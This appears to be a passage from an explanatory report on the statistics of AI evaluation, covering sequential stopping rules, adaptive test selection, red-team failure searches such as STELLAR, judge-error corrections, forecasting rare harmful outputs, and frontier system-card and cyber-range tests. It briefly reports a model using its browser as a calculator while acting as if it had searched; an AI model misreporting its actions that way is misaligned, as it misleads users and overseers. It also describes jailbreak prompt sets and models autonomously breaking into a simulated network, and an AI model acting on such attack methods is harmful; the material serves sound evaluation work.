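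The experiment compared five approaches on ten model-scenario pairings, drawn from four models and three kinds of agent, and repeated each comparison 25 times. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) cut the number of trials from 100 to 22 and the average cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064. But the agents passed every trial, so every SPRT accepted the agent after 22 trials, the fewest possible. The 78% saving therefore applies to an agent that never fails. The experiment included no planted regressions, so it does not show how often the shortened test would catch one.

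A second technique compares summaries of each run, such as the number of tokens and the pattern of steps, instead of only passes and failures. It flagged behavioral changes in 86% of cases. No change was planted, so the false alarms among these cannot be counted. The reported saving for the full system was 100% because it reanalyzed stored records and ran no new trials. According to the paper, stored records cannot show whether a new version is worse, since that version has not yet run.

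*AgentAssay* also proposes a "warm start", which uses results from an earlier version to set the starting value of Λ. This is algebraically the same as counting the old trials as trials of the new version. In the 5%-versus-10% example, 40 old trials without a failure would start Λ at −2.16, and the new version would then need only 15 successes in a row to pass. A version that fails 10% of the time has a 21% chance of doing that, although the test is meant to give it only a 5% chance of passing at all. The paper's guarantee requires the two versions to have similar pass rates, which is what a regression test is supposed to check. Using old results to decide where to test the new version avoids this problem.

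### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Many evaluators stop early without a rule like Wald's. They run an ordinary significance test and continue collecting data if the result is not yet significant. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single check chosen in advance, and each further check adds another chance. If two versions of the assistant are equally good and the developer checks at ten evenly spaced points, at least one check will show a "significant" difference about 19% of the time. With 100 checks, this rises to about 37%.

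*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators who pay for each query routinely stop early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider's withdrawal of the model. Stopping because the scores look good does harm, but stopping because the money ran out does little harm if the spending was unrelated to the scores.

A time-uniform confidence interval allows unlimited looks. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) sets out the difference. An ordinary 95% interval Cₙ satisfies

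for each n, P(p is in Cₙ) ≥ 0.95

while a time-uniform sequence of intervals satisfies

P(p is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is correct in 95% of tests at any one sample size, but the same test may produce a wrong interval at another. With a 95% confidence sequence, at least 95% of tests never produce a wrong interval at any sample size, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason.

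For pass-or-fail scores, one simple version keeps every failure rate p for which

P(exactly f failures in n trials, if the rate is p) > 0.05 / (n + 1)

After 20 failures in 400 trials, this gives an interval from 2.0% to 10.0%. An ordinary interval for the same data runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, so being able to stop at any time nearly doubles the width. More refined versions are narrower, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs some that shrink almost as fast as ordinary intervals as the number of trials grows. An evaluator who needs only a few looks at the data can instead schedule them in advance and use a stricter significance threshold. With five looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

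These guarantees still depend on what counts as one result. Ten questions in one conversation share a history, so their scores are not independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles a similar problem by scoring whole episodes, and the document assistant's developer could likewise count each conversation as one result.

### Letting a fitted model choose the next test

A stopping rule determines how many trials to run, and an adaptive selection rule also determines which conditions to test. The evaluator tests a few spread-out conditions, fits a statistical model that predicts the response and its uncertainty at untested conditions, picks the most useful condition to test next, and refits the model with the new result. Armor testers have long worked this way, using the results of earlier shots to set up the next one so that most shots are fired under conditions near the one they want to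 estimate, such as the speed at which half the projectiles get through.

The document assistant's developer could search for the document length at which answers get worse. In a first round of 20 trials each at 10, 40, 70 and 100 pages, the assistant fails 1, 1, 8 and 9 times. The fitted failure curve rises between 40 and 70 pages, so the developer runs the next batch of 20 trials at 55 pages. Each batch roughly halves the uncertain range, which shrinks from 30 pages to under 4 after three batches. The whole search takes 140 trials, including the first round. Testing at evenly spaced lengths would take 25 batches, or 500 trials, to locate the change as precisely.

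The best next test depends on the goal. In the same example, a developer has 400 trials to divide among the four combinations of language and document length. To make the four estimates as precise as possible on average, the developer should divide the trials in proportion to the standard deviation of each combination's scores, which puts 52% of them in the weak combination. To estimate the overall failure rate that users experience, the developer should divide them in proportion to each standard deviation multiplied by that combination's share of use, which puts only 15% in the weak combination.

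The developer has to estimate those standard deviations from early results, and those results can be misleading. A combination with a 2% failure rate has a 60% chance of showing no failures in its first 25 trials. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a program that used this estimate unadjusted would never test the combination again. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each combination's results prevents this.

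### Adaptive question selection from psychometrics

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, developed a different kind of adaptive selection for exams. Their model, item response theory, gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly is

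P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The answer's Fisher information, a measure of how much it reveals about θ, is a²P(1 − P). This is largest when P, the chance of a correct answer, is one half. A question that the model answers correctly half the time is about 13 times as informative as an equally discriminating question that it answers correctly 98% of the time.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes a typical procedure for language models. Every model first answers the same ten questions. The program then estimates each model's ability, gives the model the most informative remaining question, and updates the estimate. This could save many queries, since *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calculates that 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, repeated five times, would take a million queries for a single model.

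This method is efficient because it assumes that one or a few abilities explain the answers, but that assumption conflicts with coverage. If earlier models found Portuguese questions about long documents easy, the question bank will list them as easy, so the program will rarely give them to a strong new model and could miss a weakness specific to that model. The learned test order in *M³-Test* also depended on earlier models' results, though it was meant to find failures rather than measure ability. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptively chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark and that scores need a suitable correction to be reliable.

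### STELLAR's search for failures

Some evaluators want failures more than estimates. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, built a search for them at the carmaker BMW and the Technical University of Munich. The program describes each test by its content, its style and any disturbance, such as a missing word or a filler like "hm". It then works in a loop:

1. Choose 20 random combinations of features and have a language model write a prompt for each.
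2. Give the prompts to the system under test and have another model score the answers.
3. Favor the combinations that produced the worst answers, swap features between them, and change a few features at random.
4. Write and test new prompts from the results, then keep the 20 most promising combinations for the next round.

The first study tested whether six language models gave unsafe answers to malicious questions. The navigation studies tested two in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one built on public data and one from BMW. The navigation tests had 13 features, which gave 11.7 million possible combinations. Each search ran for two hours in the first study and three in the navigation studies, and the researchers averaged the results of six repetitions. The project ran more than 234,000 tests and took over 24 days of computing.

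The comparison methods, which had the same time limits, were random feature selection and four-way combinatorial testing. The safety study also included ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a table of feature combinations. STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as these methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety study, the share of its tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B. Random and combinatorial testing performed about equally well, so covering four-way combinations gave little advantage here.

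Part of the lead may come from grading errors. The grading model's F1 score, which measures agreement with human labels and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. Unlike random testing, a search that favors low grades will also favor prompts that the grader wrongly scores low. The researchers removed near-duplicate prompts, but this does not correct for the grading errors.

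Sorokin and colleagues also grouped the failing prompts by similarity and counted how many groups each method reached in the safety study.

| Model tested | STELLAR | Four-way combinations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% |

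For four of the six models, random testing found fewer failures but reached more groups. The researchers say this happened mainly on weak models, where failures are easy to find anywhere, and that STELLAR reached the most groups on GPT-5-Chat. STELLAR also reached the most groups on the navigation assistants that used GPT-5-Chat, by 3 to 9 points. This explanation is reasonable, but STELLAR found many more failures, which gave it more chances to reach each group, so even a tie suggests that its failures were more concentrated.

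The search found problems that mattered to BMW. An expert with seven years of experience in testing such systems reviewed nine types of failure in the company's assistant and said that earlier testing had missed two of them. In one, an altered sentence made the assistant misread a place name. In the other, the assistant gave drivers technical instructions, such as a filter setting. STELLAR produced 83% and 60% of the examples of these two types, respectively, but it also produced most of the failures overall, so those shares alone do not show that it is especially good at finding rare problems.

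### Correcting for tests aimed at failures

STELLAR's 27% failure rate for GPT-5-Chat, like the failure rate on a red team's prompts, does not measure how often the model gives unsafe answers in actual use, even to malicious users. An evaluator can estimate a failure rate from tests aimed at finding failures only if they know how likely each test was to be chosen.

For example, a log might contain 1,000 real questions to the document assistant, 50 of them in Portuguese about long documents. The assistant would fail 15 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950, so its true failure rate is 3.4%. After some early failures, the developer decides to test each question in this weak group with probability 0.8 and every other question with probability 0.1.

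| Group | Questions in log | Chance of selection | Tested | Failures | Failures after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, long document | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 12 | 12 / 0.8 = 15 |
| All others | 950 | 0.1 | 95 | 2 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 135 | 14 | 35 |

The raw failure rate is 14/135, or 10.4%, three times the true rate. Dividing each failure by its question's chance of selection gives 35 failures per 1,000 questions, or 3.5%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting:

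R = (1 / N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of questions in the log, πᵢ is the chance of selecting question i, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The sum covers the tested questions. A question with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten questions like it.

In a fully sequential test, the chances change after every result. If the program draws one question at a time and can draw the same one again, the corrected estimate after n draws is

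R = (1 / n) × Σ (yₜ / (N × qₜ))

where qₜ is the probability, at the moment of draw t, of choosing the question that the program then chose. Whatever happened earlier, the expected value of each term is the true failure rate, because a question that is twice as likely to appear counts half as much. The developer has to save qₜ at every draw, since reconstructing it later may be impossible.

The correction removes the bias but adds variance. In the example, each failure in the larger group counts as ten, so one more or one fewer would move the estimate by a percentage point. The correction also fails if some questions had no chance of selection. A program that always picks the most informative question gives every other question a probability of zero at that step, and weighting cannot account for questions that could never be selected. STELLAR's prompts are also difficult to correct, because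 the chance of each one depends on many rounds of selection and on the wording a language model happened to produce.

If the evaluator chose questions at random within each combination of factor levels, an easier method is to calculate a failure rate for each combination and weight it by expected use, as with a fixed design. This works even if the search determined how many trials each combination got, as long as every combination got some. Stopping trials on a combination because of its early results can still bias its rate slightly.

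### Reserving some tests for the rest of the space

Reweighting cannot help with a region the search never tested. In the page-length example, every new batch used documents of between 40 and 70 pages. If the assistant also failed on documents of about 25 pages, perhaps because the software splits files at that size, the search would have missed those failures. An evolutionary search has the same weakness, because once it finds a productive kind of prompt, most of its new tests are variations on it. The diversity-guided search described earlier counters this by rewarding variety.

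A simpler safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of the trials for conditions spread evenly over the whole space, regardless of what the search finds. With 400 trials, the developer might draw 80 uniformly at random from the assistant's 128 combinations and let the search direct the other 320. The table gives the chance that those 80 trials would miss a weak region entirely if the assistant fails 30% of the time there.

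| Conditions that define the weak region | Share of the 128 combinations | Chance that 80 spread trials show no failure there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 5% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 47% |

One failure in a new region is a reason to run more trials there, though it does not prove that the region is weak. The reserve protects well against failures that require two or three conditions but poorly against those that require five.

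A reserve can also keep the inverse-probability weights from growing too large, but the developer has to draw it from the log of real questions. If 20% of draws come from the log at random, every question has a probability of at least 0.2/N, and no failure can count as more than five failures. Trials spread evenly over the combinations do not have this effect, because the most ordinary combination makes up 11% of use but gets only 1 in 128 of the reserved trials. A developer who wants both kinds of protection can split the reserve between the two. The trials drawn from the log also give their own unbiased estimate of the failure rate, which the developer can use to check the corrected estimate.

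## How many trials a coverage claim needs

Eighty spread-out trials will usually reveal a region where the assistant fails 30% of the time, if three or fewer conditions define that region. Smaller effects and rarer failures take many more trials. The developer can calculate the number needed before testing begins, but must first decide how large a difference would matter.

### Trials for one factor and for two together

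Suppose the developer wants to detect a success rate of 90% at one level of a factor and 80% at the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of trials needed at each level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would miss a real difference of this size one time in five. Rounded up, n is 197, or about 200 trials per level.

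In the 32-run design, each of the seven factors is at its plus level in 16 runs and at its minus level in the other 16. Thirteen trials per run, or 416 in total, therefore give 208 trials at each level of every factor. Changing one factor at a time would take about 1,600 trials, with 200 in the ordinary condition and 200 after each of the seven changes.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the requirement, as the table shows.

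| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per level | Trials per run | Total for 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 13 | 416 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 43 | 1,376 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,139 | 72 | 2,304 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 145 | 4,640 |

Testing seven factors at the 5% level gives about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant even if none of them matters. Dividing the 5% equally among the seven tests lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the requirement from 13 trials per run to 20, or 640 in total. A developer who plans to check any apparent effect with new trials can reasonably accept the smaller test.

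Interactions are more expensive. Suppose the developer asks whether Portuguese lowers the success rate by 10 points more on poor scans than on digital text. The answer depends on four groups of 104 trials instead of two groups of 208. Each group's average has twice the variance, and four of them contribute to the result instead of two, so the developer needs four times as many trials, or 1,664. With 416 trials, the test would detect this interaction only about 30% of the time. (On the halved scale, this is a 5-point effect with the same standard error as a main effect.)

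### What counts as one trial

The formula treats each pass or fail like a coin toss with fixed odds. O'Brien gives two conditions for this. Trials must be independent, so an earlier trial cannot affect a later one. They must also be interchangeable, meaning the tester has controlled the factors well enough for the trials in a group to be equivalent.

To keep trials independent, the document assistant's developer should start a new conversation for each one. If the condition is "tenth question in a conversation", the first nine questions in each conversation set up the condition, and only the tenth answer counts as a result. Repeating one question in every trial would make the test useless for predicting how the assistant answers other questions. Trials with different questions are still interchangeable if the developer draws the questions at random from one pool and all the questions in a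 run have the same factor levels.

Reworded copies of one question break independence even in separate conversations. If the assistant has misread the travel policy, it will probably fail most of the ten ways of asking about it, so the ten results contain much less information than ten unrelated questions would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction, called the design effect, to prompts written from shared templates:

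design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of variants per question and r is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With ten variants correlated at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 416 trials are equivalent to about 76 independent ones. If all ten variants of a question have the same level of a factor, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect for that factor rises from about 10 points to 23.

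Real benchmarks can have design effects nearly this large or larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without adjusting for related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the usual one. On MGSM, which has the same 250 math problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, the correction added only 10% to the standard error. The models are old, so an evaluator should estimate the correlation from new results.

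The same correlation can help if the developer splits each question's variants between the levels of a factor. Suppose each question appears five times in English and five times in Portuguese. A hard question then lowers the average score in both languages, so its difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one average from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 throughout, 416 such trials measure the effect of language as precisely as 832 unrelated questions would, but they measure the overall failure rate only as precisely as 76 would.

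Asking two versions of the assistant the same questions has a similar benefit. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when the two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but Miller's assumptions give 1/12. The correct figure is 727 questions, compared with 1,454 if each model answered different questions.

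### Repeated answers and mixed models

Asking the same question again is an extreme form of clustering. In another of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain.

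Those savings don't account for the extra answers that repeats require. For the same 416 answers, asking 208 questions twice gives a third more variance than asking 416 questions once. Repeats make sense when suitable questions are scarce, as they might be for badly scanned Portuguese documents, or when the developer wants to know how inconsistent the assistant is. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to get steadier scores. A lower temperature would mean testing a different assistant from the one employees use.

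Evaluators who repeat questions also need to report whether they counted questions or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, released in 2023, reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases. Kaur points out that the developers sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. The card supports an estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual responses, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

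A mixed model accounts for shared questions and for the test factors in one analysis. For the document assistant, it could be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + u

where p is the chance of failure, the β terms describe the factors as before, and u is a random shift common to all trials on the same question. The analyst estimates how much u varies between questions, and the confidence intervals reflect that variation. Defense testers have the same problem when they run many trials on a few days. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, the random shift represents the day, which lets testers draw conclusions about performance beyond the days they observed.

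*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for benchmarks. Mixed models fitted to results from 22 frontier models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data.

The fitted model can also guide the next test. NIST compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question fairly consistently but did much better on some than on others, so adding new questions helps more than repeating the same ones. The logic questions showed the opposite pattern. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can handle the simpler corrections, calculating clustered errors and paired comparisons from ordinary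 evaluation results.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Many evaluators have a second language model grade the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a judge by its sensitivity and specificity, the two measures doctors use for a diagnostic test. For the document assistant, let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the judge reports a failure rate of q, the corrected rate is

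p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this kind of correction for disease screening in 1978. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites their paper.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good answers. If the assistant's true failure rate is 3.4%, the judge will flag 7.9% of all answers, and most of those will be good. The formula recovers the 3.4% only if the developer knows s and f. If the developer estimated the 5% from 200 hand-checked good answers, the uncertainty in that estimate alone moves the corrected rate by up to 3.4 points in either direction, as much as the rate itself. To reduce this uncertainty, the developer needs more hand-checked answers, because running more automatically graded trials doesn't affect it.

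Judge errors also reduce power. Failure rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 13.5% and 22%, and telling them apart would take about 314 trials per level instead of 197.

The problem is more serious if the judge is less accurate at one level of a factor. If it wrongly flags 5% of good English answers but 12% of good Portuguese ones, an assistant that fails 10% of the time in both languages will seem about 6 points worse in Portuguese. The developer should therefore have people check answers at both levels of any factor that could affect grading, such as language. O'Brien considers model judges suitable for simple tasks with exactly one correct answer and suggests a panel of human experts for summaries and other tasks that need judgment.

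### What a test with no failures can establish

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials with no failures show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that bound is 0.1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to a target of one failure in a billion, which would take three billion trials.

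Common safety benchmarks are much smaller than 3,000 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Clustering weakens the bound further. If the 3,000 trials were ten variants each of 300 questions, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the bound would be roughly 0.55%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between groups of prompts.

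The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Kaur gives an extreme case in which every failure lies in a region that the test almost never reaches and users almost always do. A test that finds no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks.

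For the document assistant, what 3,000 clean trials show depends on how the developer chose them. If they are a random sample of real questions, the 0.1% bound applies to the failure rate users will experience, although the rarest of the 128 combinations, at about 1 question in 33,000, would probably not appear. If the developer divides the trials equally among the 32 runs, the bound applies to an equal mixture of those 32 combinations. Each run then gets about 94 trials, enough to bound its failure rate only below about 3%. Bounding the failure rate of each of the 128 combinations below 0.1% would take 384,000 clean trials.

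The 32-run design leaves 96 of the 128 combinations, or three quarters, untested. If the assistant fails in exactly one unknown combination, the design misses the failure whenever it is in one of those 96, whether each run gets 13 trials or 13,000.

The developer can sometimes get a much tighter bound by showing that a failure is impossible in most of the space. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* does this for ordinary programs by proving most of the input space safe and sampling only the rest. Nobody can yet prove a large language model's answers safe in this way, but the ordinary software around it may allow a similar argument. For example, the assistant cannot quote a private file that it never receives. If the search software passes it private files for only 1% of questions, 3,000 trials on such questions without a leak bound the overall leak rate below 0.001%.

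Once a test has found some failures, the developer can estimate how likely the next trial is to reveal a new kind. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 3,000 questions produce 40 failures of 12 kinds, and five of those kinds appeared only once, the estimate is 5/3,000, or about 0.17%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a time-uniform upper bound, which holds at every point during testing, so the developer can stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than simple bounds based on Good–Turing. The basic method requires trials drawn from the expected pattern of use, and someone has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. A developer who lumps different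 failures together will get a bound that is too optimistic.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that passes 3,000 trials may answer billions of questions after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge that gap by measuring how close each test question comes to causing a failure. They estimate the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behavior, which can be above zero even if the model has always refused so far. They then look at the highest of these probabilities and extrapolate. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

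−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

and estimates C and k from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

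Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes much less computation than sampling and grading thousands of answers.

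Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the more realistic measurement practical. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The weighting uses the same principle as correcting for tests aimed at failures, applied to answers instead of questions. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

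The brute-force results show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with no randomness. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%.

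That sensitivity matters for forecasting, because a test set with only one wording of each request can miss the riskiest wordings. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst case for queries they had held back, but they had split the rewordings at random. The test and held-back sets therefore contained versions of the same requests, so the forecast was not tested on new subjects.

Both forecasting methods assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, the forecast tends to be too low.

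OpenAI reduces this problem by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared in the new answers and compared these rates with the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 84% of the behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

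For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering could reduce.

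The study also left out conversations with file attachments and all enterprise traffic, so its accuracy may not carry over to a product like the document assistant. It sampled about 1.3 million conversations, more than most evaluators could, but still could not measure the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. They add that this would not be enough for failures caused by a new ability or tool if old conversations give the model too little reason to use it.

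## How current frontier evaluations choose their test cases

OpenAI can replay old conversations because it runs the service that produced them. Outside evaluators usually don't have access to such conversations, so they reuse existing questions, write new ones, or collect cases that earlier models handled badly. The method they choose determines what the score measures.

### Where benchmark questions come from

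The 27% figure for convenience sampling quoted earlier comes from *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. In the same review, only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models.

One of their examples is a benchmark that borrows questions from a math exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it does arithmetic with large numbers. In experimental design terms, number size is a factor that the writers fixed at its easy level for reasons unrelated to language models.

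A convenience sample for the document assistant would have gaps too. If its developer took 400 questions from the company's help desk archive, the test would leave out anything employees never thought to ask the help desk.

### OpenAI's system cards

A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. To test how the model handles harmful requests, OpenAI used difficult conversations from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic and gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

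The choice of cases also affects comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe because each fails on 1,000 of the same 10,000 real conversations, and both fail on 500 of them. On a benchmark made from the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time. The new model looks twice as safe because the benchmark leaves out the 500 conversations on which only it fails. If the developer adds those, each model fails on 1,000 of the 1,500 conversations.

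A similar effect occurs in the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score lower. The test is also close to a designed experiment, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The source of the attack is therefore a factor with two equally common levels, and comparing them shows whether the model learned to resist attacks in general or only familiar ones. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the results.

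In another test, attackers talk with the model and adapt to its answers. The attackers get n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists all n, which is the right measure when users are hostile.

OpenAI organizes its system cards mainly by type of harm or behavior. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has headings that include jailbreaks, health and hallucinations. Readers can learn from these categories which failures OpenAI looked for. To judge coverage, they also need to know the test conditions, such as language, conversation length and available tools, and which of these OpenAI tested together.

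### Twelve runs at one point in the space

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route into a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts. The builders deliberately did not plant such a route.

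GPT-6.2 Astra completed the new range without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. All three models faced the same network, so differences between networks cannot explain the gap. A comparison with April is harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range that month, but that range was small and weakly defended, and the institute cannot quantify how much harder the new one is.

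GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 runs of the test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If its success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Its success rate is therefore high under the conditions of the test, which the table lists as factors.

| Factor | Level in the test | An untested level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards | Off | On, as in public use |
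| Defenders | Automated controls only | A security team that watches and responds |
| Starting access | Some internal systems, but no login credentials | Outside the network |
| Internet access | Off | On |
| Network | Fairly small, without cloud systems or real users | A typical corporate network |

These five factors, with two levels each, make 32 combinations, and the institute tested one. A setup error gave the models more starting access than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Several of the levels made the attack easier, but the small network could have made it easier or harder, since it had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

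All 12 runs also used the same network. If a model that breaks into a network once nearly always does so again, the 12 results provide about as much information about company networks in general as one result would.

A shortage of trials did not cause this. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168, so 12 such runs would cost roughly $2,000, while the network took five months to design, build and secure. Some factors can be tested without building a new network. For example, the institute could divide 12 runs equally among the four combinations of safeguards on or off and access from inside or outside. If the model succeeded in all three runs of a combination, the lower bound on its success rate would be only 37%, but the test would show whether the safeguards stop an attacker who is already inside the network. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately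 in the next version, which Thesis9 says will separate breaking in from moving around inside.

### When one success is enough

A single point in the space can be enough for the institute's purpose. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

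The second definition is close to a claim that something is possible. One convincing success is strong evidence for it, and failures under other conditions would not refute it. Repeated runs help rule out luck and show what the attack costs, but an evaluator learns more by checking whether the target was really hardened and whether the model found the route itself. This is why the unintended access matters. The word "many" makes the first definition partly a claim about coverage, because a model could succeed on one network and fail on most others.

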